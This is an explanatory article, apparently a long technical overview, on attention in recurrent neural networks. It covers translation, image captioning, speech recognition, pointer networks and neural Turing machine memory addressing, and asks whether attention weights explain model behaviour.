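# Attention in augmented recurrent neural networks, and whether attention weights explain what a model does

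## Recurrent networks and the fixed-size summary

Attention is a method neural networks use to combine many pieces of information into one. The network computes a weight for each piece, with the weights summing to 1, and takes the weighted average. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers added attention to recurrent neural networks, then the usual design for text and speech, and used it for translation, image captioning, external memory and simple programs. The weights are easy to draw as a grid or as shading over a sentence, and many readers treated these drawings as explanations of what the network did. Starting in 2019, a series of experiments tested whether they were. By then attention had become the core of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, so the dispute continued after recurrent networks were no longer the usual design.

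### The recurrent network and its training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. An ordinary network takes an input of fixed length, which suits an image of known size and does not suit a sentence. A recurrent network takes the sequence one item at a time. It carries a vector from step to step, the hidden state h_t, and computes each new state from the previous one and the current input x_t:

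h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t)

The function f stays the same at every step, so one network can process five words or fifty. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) describes the simplest version, in which f multiplies both vectors by parameter matrices, adds the results and maps each component into the range from 0 to 1. The hidden state is the same length after fifty words as after one, so whatever the network retains of those fifty words has to fit into it.

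Training means finding good parameters, and the standard method is gradient descent. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains it with a ball on a hillside in the dark. The height of the ground is the cost J, a measure of how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. One lets the ball roll a little, stops it, lets it roll a little more, and so on to the bottom. In symbols, each parameter θ_i changes by a small step against its slope:

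θ_i → θ_i − ε · ∂J/∂θ_i

If the step size ε is small enough, each step lowers the cost by about ε times the squared length of the gradient. Gradient descent can still stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest point.

The training program finds the slope of the loss for a parameter deep inside the network by multiplying derivatives along the chain of operations from that parameter to the loss. In a recurrent network, this chain has a link for every word. When most of the derivatives are below 1, their product shrinks towards zero over a long sentence, and the early words lose their effect on training.

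The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eases this problem. It adds a second vector, the cell state c_t, and controls it with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the previous hidden state and the current input. In the version that Hanada presents:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

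The sign ⊙ means componentwise multiplication. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate content c̃_t enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the result reaches the hidden state. The direct derivative of a component of c_t with respect to its predecessor is the forget gate's value, so a gate that stays at 0.99 preserves about 60 per cent of the signal over fifty steps, whereas a factor of 0.5 would leave less than one part in 10^15. The network can also hold one component fixed while it overwrites another. But the number of components is finite, and Hanada cites this limit as the motivation for attention.

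A recurrent network that reads from left to right has no information about the words after the one it is reading. A bidirectional network runs two recurrent networks over the sentence, one forwards and one backwards, and joins their hidden states at each position. The joined vector holds some information about the whole sentence, but most about the words near that position, because recurrent networks represent recent inputs best.

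### Why a discrete choice blocks the gradient

Gradient descent works only if a small change in a parameter makes a small change in the cost. Picking one item from a list breaks that condition. Suppose a network gives three items the scores 2, 1 and 0 and passes on the item with the highest score. If the second score rises to 1.1, the output doesn't change. The derivative is zero, so it doesn't show whether raising that score would reduce the cost. Once the second score passes 2, the output switches to the second item. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) notes that the derivatives of any unit with a binary output are zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, so gradients never flow through the unit.

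The softmax function offers a way round. It turns a list of scores e_1, e_2, … into positive weights that sum to 1:

α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

Softmax turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 into the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second score rises to 1.1, the weights become 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09. If the network passes on the weighted average of the three items instead of only the highest-scoring one, the operation is differentiable. A small change in any score then changes the output slightly, so gradient descent can adjust the scores. Networks also use softmax at their output to convert the scores for the words in the vocabulary into probabilities.

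### Translation through one vector

In 2014 several groups used recurrent networks to translate whole sentences, with a design known as the encoder-decoder. One network, the encoder, reads the source sentence word by word and emits nothing. Its last hidden state, v, then stands for the entire sentence. A second network, the decoder, starts from v and produces the translation one word at a time. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, write the probability of a translation y_1, …, y_T' of the sentence x_1, …, x_T as a product:

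p(y_1, …, y_T' | x_1, …, x_T) = Π_t p(y_t | v, y_1, …, y_(t-1))

Each factor is a softmax over the vocabulary. The decoder feeds each word it produces into the next step and stops when it produces an end-of-sentence symbol. Beam search looks for the most probable translation by keeping a few of the best partial translations at each step and dropping the rest. Both networks are differentiable, so the encoder and decoder train together on pairs of sentences.

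The source sentence enters this product only through v, which has the same size whether the sentence has six words or sixty. Cho and colleagues used 1,000 hidden units. Sutskever and colleagues used a four-layer LSTM that represented each sentence with 8,000 numbers.

### The evidence that length hurts

Cho and colleagues measured what this costs. They trained two models to translate English into French, on sentence pairs of at most 30 words and with a vocabulary of the 30,000 most frequent words in each language. One had a recurrent encoder. The other had a convolutional encoder, which merges neighbouring words level by level until a single vector remains. Both had a recurrent decoder. For comparison they ran Moses, an established system that translates phrase by phrase from statistics. The measure was BLEU, which scores the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one, and higher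 is better. The test scores were:

| System | All sentences | 10–20 words | 10–20 words, no unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder | 13.92 | 20.99 | 27.03 |
| Convolutional encoder | 9.97 | 17.50 | 22.94 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 32.00 | 35.40 |

Both neural models translated short sentences reasonably well, but their scores dropped steeply as sentences got longer, and Moses tended to score higher on the longer ones. Rare words also seemed to lower the scores (last column). The sample translations show the problem more clearly than the averages. One long source sentence was about the balance between access to licensed marijuana and a ban on cannabis businesses near schools. The recurrent model produced fluent but inaccurate French that referred to children's rights within the limits of a blood-collection business.

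According to Cho and colleagues, the most obvious hypothesis was that a fixed-length vector lacks the capacity for a long sentence with a complicated structure, so the network loses some topics in order to keep others. They were not sure of this. Two very different encoders had failed in the same way, which they took as a hint that the decoder might be the cause. The training set may also have contributed, since it had no sentences longer than 30 words, although they saw a similar trend when they raised the limit to 50.

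*Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014) reports a companion experiment that cut each source sentence into segments, translated them separately and joined the results. The test score rose from 13.92 to 20.86. Even cutting at random places, with segments of similar length, raised it to 16.60. This confirms that sentence length caused the problem, but it doesn't show why, because short segments are easier for both the encoder and the decoder and also stay within the lengths seen in training.

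Sutskever and colleagues also passed everything through one vector, but their model's quality did not drop on sentences under 35 words and dropped only slightly on the longest. They credited feeding in the source sentence backwards, which alone raised a single model's score from 25.9 to 30.6, with the largest benefit on long sentences. Reversal leaves the average distance between a source word and its translation unchanged, but it puts the first few source words close to their translations, which gives gradient descent some short connections to start from. The vector was the same size in both directions, so capacity cannot have been the only thing limiting the unreversed model, and part of the difficulty was in training it. However, *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) points out that the trick relies on the two languages having much the same word order, or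 at least on their sentences starting with the same words.

The best evidence that the fixed-size summary is a bottleneck comes from a model that removes it. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) conjectured that the fixed-length vector was limiting translation quality. They built a model that keeps one vector per source word and lets the decoder take an attention-weighted average of them, then trained it and a plain encoder-decoder on the same data with the same procedure. When training sentences were limited to 30 words, the BLEU scores were 21.50 with attention and 13.93 without. With a 50-word limit, they were 26.75 and 17.82. The attention model trained with the 50-word limit showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more, where the plain model's score dropped dramatically. However, only the attention model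 had a bidirectional encoder, so attention may not account for the whole difference.

Later work narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) reports a much deeper encoder-decoder without attention that beat the four-layer model of Sutskever and colleagues at nearly all sentence lengths. On long sentences, it did worse than the version with attention, which still performed well beyond 70 words.

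In newer recurrent designs, it is still hard to separate the limits set by capacity from those set by training. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, studied models that compress their whole history into a state of fixed size, and tested how many arbitrary pairs of symbols such a model can store and look up. The number grew roughly in proportion to the state, at about one pair for every 32 numbers in it, so the size of the state does limit recall. After dedicated training, a single layer of the size used in their language models retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. Yet ordinary language-model training left a representative model of this kind unable to copy reliably from its own context. Pari, Bahlous-Boldi and Agrawal (2026), in *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks*, describe a further handicap. A recurrent model has to compress each input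 before there is any sign of what the input will be needed for. The 2014 encoder had the same handicap, because it completed its summary before the decoder produced a word.

### Augmented recurrent networks

By 2016 attention had spread well beyond translation. In September of that year Olah and Carter (2016), in *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, an illustrated article in the online journal Distill, gathered four extensions of the recurrent network under one name. Both worked at Google Brain, Google's research group for deep learning. The four "augmented" networks were:

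- neural Turing machines, which have an external memory to read and write;
- attentional interfaces, through which a network draws on selected parts of an input or of another network's output;
- adaptive computation time, which varies the number of computing steps spent on each item;
- neural programmers, which call built-in operations one after another.

The classification rests on a claim about what these have in common. Each extension poses a discrete choice, about which memory slot to read, which word to use, how many steps to run or which operation to apply, and a discrete choice blocks the gradient. Each escapes in the same way. The network takes all the options, each to some extent, and averages the results. Where an ordinary program would return the option v_j for one chosen j, these networks return

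r = Σ_j α_j · v_j

and gradient descent can then train whatever produces the weights α_j. Olah and Carter contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries one path and learns from how it turned out: "Attention takes every direction at a fork, and then merges the paths back together."

The claim correctly explains why the four augmentations can be trained, with two qualifications. First, their common element is the weighted average, and the weights need not come from a softmax (adaptive computation time gets them in another way). Second, the average is close to a single option only when one weight is close to 1. When the weights are spread out, the result is a mixture that may resemble none of the options, and the method works only where the rest of the network can use such a mixture. Olah and Carter make the related point that engineers can design a memory to permit fractional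 reading and writing.

A network that takes every option has to compute every option at every step, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of options, such as the number of slots in a memory. Attending to only a few slots would reduce the computation, but if the right slots depend on what they contain, the obvious way to find them is to examine them all. The translation model of Bahdanau and colleagues computes a weight for every pair of a source word and a target word, or 900 weights for a 30-word sentence with a 30-word translation. They judged this manageable for sentences of 15 to 40 words, but warned that it might rule out using the model for some other tasks.

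Those 900 weights can also be printed as a grid. Bahdanau and colleagues printed such grids and wrote that they show which source positions the model treated as more important for each word of the translation. Olah and Carter drew similar pictures for several of their four extensions to help readers understand what the networks do. Such a grid accurately records weights that the network computed and used. But each weight applies to a hidden state, which in a bidirectional encoder carries information from the whole sentence, and the weighted average is only one of the decoder's inputs. It is therefore unclear whether the grid explains why the network gave its answer.

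## Attention over an input sequence or image

The translation model that Bahdanau and colleagues built in 2014 computes and applies its attention weights in a few steps. Later models for captions, speech and geometry changed some of these steps, which affects how closely a weight is tied to the output.

### From encoder states to the next word

The bidirectional encoder keeps one vector h_j of 2,000 numbers for each source word j, so a 30-word sentence leaves 30 such vectors. To produce word i of the translation, the decoder starts from its previous state s_(i-1) and the previous word y_(i-1), and goes through five steps:

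1. It computes a score for every source word, e_ij = a(s_(i-1), h_j), where a is a small neural network.
2. It turns the scores e_ij into weights α_ij with softmax.
3. It averages the source vectors with these weights, which gives the context vector c_i = Σ_j α_ij · h_j.
4. It computes its new state, s_i = f(s_(i-1), y_(i-1), c_i).
5. It computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary from s_i, y_(i-1) and c_i.

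In the terms that later became standard, s_(i-1) is the query, which the network compares with each item's key. The vector that each item contributes to the average is its value. Here h_j is both the key and the value.

The training data contain only pairs of sentences and don't show which source word corresponds to which target word. Gradient descent adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model to make the correct translations more probable. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest reading α_ij as the probability that target word i is a translation of source word j, which makes c_i an expected value. This is an interpretation, since the model never samples a source word from these probabilities. They point out that the model becomes a plain encoder-decoder if c_i is always the last state of the forward encoder.

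### Additive and dot-product scores

Bahdanau and colleagues used what is now called the additive score. For a source vector h and a query q,

e = v · tanh(W_1 h + W_2 q)

The learned matrices W_1 and W_2 map the two vectors to the same dimension, tanh maps each component of their sum into the range from −1 to 1, and the dot product with the learned vector v reduces the result to one number. Without the tanh, the score would be v · W_1 h plus v · W_2 q, and the second term is the same for every source word. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the weights would no longer depend on the query.

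The alternative is the dot-product score:

e = h · q

The dot-product score, q · h, is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. It has no parameters and takes less computation, but it needs vectors of equal length. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tested it alongside a "general" score, q · W h, whose learned matrix W removes that restriction. They also tried a "location" score, which depends on the decoder's state and the position in the sentence but not on the source vectors.

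### A worked example

Suppose a sentence has three words, with the source vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the scoring network gives them the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The context vector is

0.665 · (1,0) + 0.245 · (0,1) + 0.090 · (1,1) = (0.755, 0.335)

This vector is closest to the first source vector but equal to none of them. The third source vector is the sum of the other two, so a dot-product or general score would have to give it the sum of their scores, 2 + 1 = 3. An additive score can give it 0 because tanh is nonlinear. A dot product can also give it 0 if the network computes separate keys from the source vectors with a nonlinear function.

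To see how training changes the weights, let L be the loss and let u_j be the rate at which L falls as the weight on source vector j grows, that is, u_j = −h_j · ∂L/∂c. Gradient descent then pushes each score by an amount proportional to

−∂L/∂e_j = α_j · (u_j − ū), where ū = Σ_k α_k · u_k

A score rises if its source vector is more useful than the current weighted average and falls if it is less useful. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives this rule and notes that it has the same form as an update in reinforcement learning, where an action becomes more likely if its reward is above average.

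Suppose the loss in the example falls by one unit for each unit increase in the second component of the context vector. Then u = (0, 1, 1) and ū = 0.335, and the pushes on the three scores are −0.223, +0.163 and +0.060. If gradient descent could change the scores directly by these amounts, the new weights would be 0.581, 0.314 and 0.104, and the context vector would be (0.686, 0.419). In practice, gradient descent changes the parameters that produce the scores, and the model uses the same parameters for every sentence.

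The second and third source vectors are equally useful here, but the second gets a push nearly three times as large because its weight is larger. A source vector with a weight of 0.001 would get almost no push, however useful it was. Early differences between weights can therefore persist.

Training changes the source vectors as well. The gradient that reaches h_j through the average is multiplied by α_j, so the vectors with the largest weights change most. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) describes values as pulled towards the outputs that use them, in proportion to the weights. In the example, the first source vector already has two thirds of the weight, and the loss would also fall if the encoder learned to increase that vector's second component. The decoder can thus get the information it needs without any change in the attention weights.

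### What attention did for translation

BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality at the time, comes from Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, who introduced it in *Bleu* (2002). For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of the machine's sequences that also occur in a human translation. It combines the four shares p_1 to p_4 as a geometric mean and multiplies by a penalty B for output that is too short:

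BLEU = 100 · B · (p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4)^(1/4)

A correct translation in different words gets a low score, so BLEU is mainly useful for comparing systems on the same test set.

On English to French, attention added roughly eight to nine points to the plain encoder-decoder's score, and the attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words beat the plain model trained on sentences of up to 50. When Bahdanau and colleagues trained their best model for 252 hours instead of 111, its score rose by 1.7 points to 28.45, still below Moses's 33.30. On sentences containing only words in the 30,000-word vocabulary, the attention model scored 36.15 and Moses 35.63, although Moses had used an additional 418 million words of text in one language.

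One test sentence shows how the model without attention failed on long sentences. The sentence defined an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit a patient to a hospital or medical centre to carry out a diagnosis or a procedure, based on the doctor's status as a health care worker. That model translated it correctly as far as "medical centre", but then deviated from the source's meaning and ended with "based on his state of health". The model with attention translated the whole sentence correctly.

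Luong and colleagues found similar benefits when translating English to German with a four-layer LSTM that already used reversed source sentences and dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Without attention, the model scored 14.0. Adding attention with the location score raised this to 16.8, and feeding each attention result into the decoder's next step raised it to 18.1. Again, quality did not fall as sentences got longer. Attention also improved the translation of names. For example, the model with attention copied "Miranda Kerr" correctly, where the model without it wrote "Lucas Miranda". An ensemble of eight attention models scored 23.0, compared with 20.7 for the phrase-based system that had won the 2014 competition.

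They also tried two versions of local attention, which averages only over a window of up to 21 source positions. One version centres the window on the position with the same number as the target word. The other predicts a centre from the decoder's state and reduces the weights of positions further from it. The table's last column gives the score after replacing unknown words in the output using the source words that the weights point to.

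| Attention | Score function | BLEU | With unknown words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | location | 18.1 | 19.3 |
| Global | dot product | 18.6 | 20.5 |
| Global | general | 17.3 | 19.1 |
| Local, same position | general | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| Local, predicted position | dot product | 18.0 | 19.6 |
| Local, predicted position | general | 19.0 | 20.9 |

No score function was best in every setting. In experiments by Luong and colleagues, the dot product did better with global attention and the general score did better with local attention, though they lacked the resources to run every combination. Their version of the additive score did poorly, but they had simplified it by replacing the matrix for the source vectors with the identity, so this was not a fair test. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) found that the additive score was slightly but consistently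 better than the multiplicative one, which takes less computation. The choice of score function seems to matter much less than having attention at all.

The location score produces weights without comparing anything with the source vectors. Replacing unknown words added 1.2 points with this score and 1.6 to 1.9 with the others, which suggests that the location score's weights often pointed to the wrong source word. Yet adding attention with this score had improved translation by 2.8 points, so a model can benefit from attention even when its weights are a poor guide to which word translates which.

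Luong and colleagues also compared the weights with word alignments made by people for 508 sentence pairs, treating the source word with the largest weight as the aligned word. The alignment error rate was 0.34 for local attention at the same position and 0.36 for local attention at a predicted position, even though the second translated better. The alignment program Berkeley Aligner had an error rate of 0.32. For scores that use the source vectors, Luong and colleagues matched the weights at each step with the word the decoder had just received as input, although those weights help to predict the next word. So even in a model with reasonable alignments, it is not obvious which output word a set of weights belongs to.

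Part of the benefit of attention may come from easier training. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, models without attention performed surprisingly poorly, even though they had encoder information at every decoder step. The models with attention also had much larger gradient updates to their decoder states throughout training. The paper leaves open whether attention is "purely a vehicle for easier optimization". This explanation would fit the result with the location score, but neither experiment separates the effect of better access to the source from that of better gradients.

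### Soft and hard attention in image captioning

All the models so far use soft attention, which averages over many items. Hard attention picks only one. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) trained models of both kinds to caption photographs, so their results allow a direct comparison.

Their encoder is a convolutional network that other researchers had already trained to classify images. It turns each picture into 196 vectors of 512 numbers, one for each location in a 14 by 14 grid. Neighbouring vectors draw on heavily overlapping parts of the picture. The decoder is an LSTM that writes one word at a time. Before each word, a small network scores every location using that location's vector and the decoder's previous hidden state, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The LSTM's initial state is computed from the unweighted average of all 196 vectors, so the decoder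 has some information about the whole picture before it computes any weights.

The soft version takes the weighted average of the 196 vectors, and ordinary gradient descent trains it from end to end. Xu and colleagues added a penalty to the loss,

λ · Σ_i (1 − Σ_t α_ti)²

which encourages each location i to receive a total weight near 1 over the whole caption. The penalty raised the BLEU score and gave richer captions. It also means that the weights partly reflect a rule that the designers imposed, because a location gets some weight over the caption even if no word needs it.

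The hard version treats the weights as probabilities, draws one location at random and passes only its vector to the LSTM. An exact calculation of a caption's probability would have to cover every possible sequence of locations, which for ten words means 196^10, or nearly 10^23. Xu and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound on the log-probability and estimate its gradient from samples. For a sampled sequence of locations s and a caption y, the main part of the estimate is

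∂ log p(y | s) / ∂W + λ_r · (log p(y | s) − b) · ∂ log p(s) / ∂W

where W stands for the parameters, λ_r is a constant that sets the strength of the second term and b is a running average of past log-probabilities. The first term makes the caption more probable given the sampled locations. The second makes those locations more likely in future if the caption came out more probable than the running average, and less likely otherwise. This is REINFORCE, a standard method of reinforcement learning.

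Such estimates are noisy, since one unusually good or bad sample can change the parameters a lot. The running average reduces the noise. Xu and colleagues also added a term that keeps the probabilities spread out, and during training they used the soft average instead of a sampled location for half of the images, chosen at random. According to *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference* (2017), noisy gradients make hard attention slow to train and lead to worse solutions. The paper proposes a second network, used only in training, to suggest better locations.

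Hard attention can reduce computation because the later layers need to process only the chosen item. It saves little in this captioning model, because the encoder has already produced all 196 vectors and the decoder still scores every one, so only the averaging is avoided. The savings are larger when processing each item takes a lot of computation and the network can select an item before processing it.

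Xu and colleagues tested both versions on three collections of captioned photographs. BLEU-4 is BLEU with sequences of up to four words, calculated here without the penalty for short output. METEOR also measures overlap with captions written by people.

| Dataset | Soft, BLEU-4 | Hard, BLEU-4 | Soft, METEOR | Hard, METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 19.5 | 21.3 | 18.93 | 20.30 |
| Flickr30k | 19.1 | 19.9 | 18.49 | 18.46 |
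| COCO | 24.3 | 25.0 | 23.90 | 23.04 |

Hard attention had the higher BLEU-4 score on all three datasets, but soft attention had the higher METEOR score on COCO, the largest, and there was practically no difference in METEOR on Flickr30k. Each score is a single figure with no estimate of variation between training runs, so the comparison doesn't settle which is better. Attention also helped much less in image captioning than in translation. A Google system without attention had reached a BLEU-4 score of 24.6 on COCO, although it combined several models and was tested on a different split of the data.

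The two versions also differ in what a weight means. In the hard version, a weight of 0.6 is the probability of drawing that location, and after the draw the context vector contains only the drawn location's vector. In the soft version, 0.6 is the location's share in a weighted average of all the locations' vectors. Xu and colleagues argue that the soft model approximates an average of the model's predictions over all possible locations, which holds if the layers after attention are close to linear. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (2018) stresses that soft attention is formally a different model, so one cannot assume that its weights are probabilities.

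The comparison with human sight is also weaker for soft attention. WildML's *Attention and Memory in Deep Learning and NLP* describes attention mechanisms as very loosely based on human vision, which is sharp in one region and less sharp around it. The captioning model, however, processes all 196 locations at the same resolution before it weights any of them.

### Transcribing speech

Speech makes the input much longer. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that turns a recording into text one character at a time. The network receives a vector of 40 numbers for every 10 milliseconds of sound, so ten seconds of speech give 1,000 vectors. For a 100-character transcript, attention over all the vectors would need 100,000 scores.

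Chan and colleagues shortened the sequence inside the encoder. Above a first bidirectional LSTM layer they stacked three more, each of which joins neighbouring pairs of vectors from the layer below and so halves their number. The 1,000 vectors become 125, and the 100,000 scores become 12,500. Without this pyramid, the error rate was still much higher after a month of training. The score is a dot product between the outputs of two small networks, one applied to the decoder's state and the other to the encoder's vector:

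e = φ(s) · ψ(h)

The key ψ(h) is now separate from the value h, so the features that determine a weight can differ from those the decoder receives. After training, most of the weight usually fell on a few vectors. The weights also moved through the recording in order, although the design did not require this.

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On Google voice searches, the network had an error rate of 14.1 per cent by itself and 10.3 per cent when a separate language model re-ranked its 32 best transcripts, compared with 8.0 per cent for Google's best conventional system. Two years later, Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, reported 5.6 per cent for an improved version and 6.7 per cent for the best conventional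 system on a voice search task. Among other changes, they had the network output pieces of words instead of single characters and trained it to reduce word errors directly.

Without attention, the decoder in the original network largely memorised the training transcripts, despite having three million of them, and its output hardly depended on the sound. Chan and colleagues had expected trouble with repeated words, since the same sound gives similar keys at several points in the recording. When a speaker said "cancel" three times, the weights did become somewhat more spread out, but the transcript was correct. The network did worse on long recordings, mostly because it left out words, and on recordings of one or two words.

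The decoder's own state can also lead to transcripts that don't match the sound. For a recording that contained "triple a", meaning the American roadside service AAA, the four most probable transcripts included "aaa", "triple a" and "xxx", although "x" sounds nothing like "a". Chan and colleagues suspect that the decoder had learned to associate "triple" with "xxx", a very common phrase in its training data. So even when the attention weights pick out the right part of a recording, the next character may depend more on the text the decoder has already seen.

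### Pointer networks

A pointer network uses its attention weights as its output. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, designed it for problems whose answer is a list of positions in the input. One such problem is finding a convex hull, which means listing in order the corner points of the smallest convex shape that contains a given set of points in a plane. The number of possible answers at each step equals the number of points, so an ordinary decoder, whose output vocabulary has a fixed size, would need separate training for each number of points.

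The pointer network has an encoder, a decoder and the additive score, as in the translation model. For each input j, with encoder state e_j, and the decoder's current state d_i, it computes

u_j = v · tanh(W_1 e_j + W_2 d_i)

p(the next output is input j) = exp(u_j) / Σ_k exp(u_k)

A pointer network uses attention to choose one of its inputs. Its softmax has one entry per input, however many there are, and the network copies the chosen input into the decoder for the next step. It doesn't average the encoder states into a context vector.

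The idea came from an ordinary attention model that Vinyals and colleagues had first trained on the convex hull, when they noticed that its weights pointed to the correct answers. On sets of 50 points, the encoder-decoder without attention got the exact hull in 1.9 per cent of cases, the one with attention in 38.9 per cent and the pointer network in 72.6 per cent. Perhaps the ordinary attention model often gave the right point the most weight, but that information was lost in the average and the layers after it. But the pointer network's training also differs, because its loss depends directly on the weights. In the translation model, the loss depends on the weights only through the context vector. In the pointer network, the push on each score is 1 − α_j for the correct input and −α_j for every other. With the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the worked example, and the second input correct, the pushes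 are −0.665, +0.755 and −0.090.

Pointer networks also work on inputs longer than those in training, within limits. A model trained on 5 to 50 points found the exact hull in 50.3 per cent of cases with 100 points, 22.1 per cent with 200 and 1.3 per cent with 500. Its mistakes were mostly small, and even with 500 points its shapes covered 99.2 per cent of the correct area. Pointer networks did less well on harder problems such as Delaunay triangulation, which joins the points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. They got the triangulation exactly right for 80.7 per cent of sets of 5 points, 22.6 per cent of sets of 10 and none of the sets of 50.

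Vinyals and colleagues also tried the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 10 cities, the network's trips averaged 2.88 units, against an optimum of 2.87. A network trained on 5 to 20 cities still did well at 25, but at 50 its trips averaged 7.66, longer than those from all three simple algorithms tested (5.79 to 6.46). Above 20 cities, the search had to exclude invalid trips, because the network sometimes repeated a city or left one out.

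Later researchers kept the pointer and replaced other parts. According to *Tile Networks* (2023), Nazari and colleagues replaced the recurrent encoder with a simpler network and trained with reinforcement learning in 2018, and Kool and colleagues used an encoder built on attention in 2019. *Learning Geometric Combinatorial Optimization Problems using Self-attention and Domain Knowledge* (2021) reports better triangulations than earlier neural methods. It attributes the improvement to self-attention, in which the items of one sequence attend to each other, and to a rule that penalises triangles violating the Delaunay condition.

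A weight of 0.9 in a pointer network is a 90 per cent probability of choosing that input. Giving another input the largest weight changes the network's first choice, because no later layer can compensate. In the translation, captioning and speech models, the weights first produce a context vector, which the decoder combines with its own state before choosing a word. But even a pointer network's weights don't explain why it chose an input. That choice depends on the encoder and decoder states used to compute the weights, and each of those states already combines information from many inputs.

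## External memory read and written by attention

In the translation, captioning and speech models, the encoder computes a set of vectors once and the decoder only reads them. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) introduced a network with a memory that it can also write to. The name refers to Alan Turing's theoretical computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.

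A neural Turing machine consists of a memory and a controller. The memory is a table of N slots, each holding a vector. Most of Graves and colleagues' experiments used 128 slots of 20 numbers each. The controller is a neural network that receives the input, produces the output, and reads and writes the memory through components called heads. It can be an LSTM or a feedforward network, which has no hidden state. Adding slots to the memory doesn't add parameters, whereas an LSTM's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its hidden state's size.

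### Reading and writing

At each step, a read head produces one attention weight w(i) for every slot i and returns the weighted average of the slot vectors M(i):

r = Σ_i w(i) · M(i)

Writing takes two operations, which Graves and colleagues modelled on the gates of the LSTM. The write head has its own weights and also produces an erase vector e, with components between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. It first erases and then adds:

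M'(i) = M(i) ⊙ (1 − w(i) · e)

M_new(i) = M'(i) + w(i) · a

Suppose a slot holds (1, 0) and the write head gives it a weight of 0.9, with the erase vector (1, 1) and the add vector (0, 1). Erasing leaves (0.1, 0) and adding gives (0.1, 0.9), which is mostly the new content with some of the old. If the next slot holds (1, 1) and gets the remaining weight of 0.1, it becomes (0.9, 1.0), even though the write was meant for the first slot. A head can also erase only part of a slot. For example, the erase vector (1, 0) affects only the first component.

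Spread-out weights do more harm here than in translation, because writing with them damages stored content that the network may need much later, whereas reading with them affects one step.

### The four steps of addressing

The controller computes five things for each head: a key k, a key strength β, a gate g, a set of shift weights s and a sharpening exponent γ. The head's weights come from these in four steps:

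1. Match by content. The head compares the key with every slot and applies softmax: w_c(i) = exp(β · K(k, M(i))) / Σ_j exp(β · K(k, M(j))). K is the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths.
2. Interpolate with the previous weights: w_g = g · w_c + (1 − g) · w_previous.
3. Shift: w_s(i) = Σ_j w_g(j) · s(i − j). Positions run in a circle, so the last slot is next to the first.
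4. Sharpen: w(i) = w_s(i)^γ / Σ_j w_s(j)^γ, with γ at least 1.

The key strength β is needed because cosine similarity never exceeds 1. Suppose one of 128 slots matches the key perfectly and the others have similarity 0. The matching slot gets a weight of 0.02 with β = 1 and 0.99 with β = 10.

As an example of the last two steps, suppose a memory of four slots has weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0) after interpolation, and the shift weights are 0.9 for moving one place forward and 0.1 for staying put. The third slot receives 0.9 · 0.8 from the second slot and keeps 0.1 · 0.1 from its own weight, for a total of 0.73. The same calculation for all four slots gives (0.01, 0.17, 0.73, 0.09). The peak has moved from the second slot to the third but dropped from 0.8 to 0.73. Sharpening with γ = 2 squares these weights and divides by the sum of the squares, which gives about (0.00, 0.05, 0.93, 0.01).

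Without sharpening, the blur builds up. If a head starts with all its weight on one slot and makes this shift twenty times, the slot twenty places on has a weight of only 0.9^20, or about 0.12.

The gate and the shift together allow different kinds of access. With g = 1 and no shift, the head finds a slot by its content. With g = 1 and a shift of one, it finds the slot after the matching one, which is useful for reading part of a stored block. With g = 0 and a shift of one, it ignores content and moves through memory one slot at a time.

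Graves and colleagues use the example of multiplying x by y to explain why a network needs access by location. The procedure has to work for any two values, so the network can't find the variables by what they contain. In principle, a slot could store its own address as part of its content, and matching by content would then be enough. In their experiments, however, built-in access by location was essential for some forms of generalisation.

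### Copying beyond the training lengths

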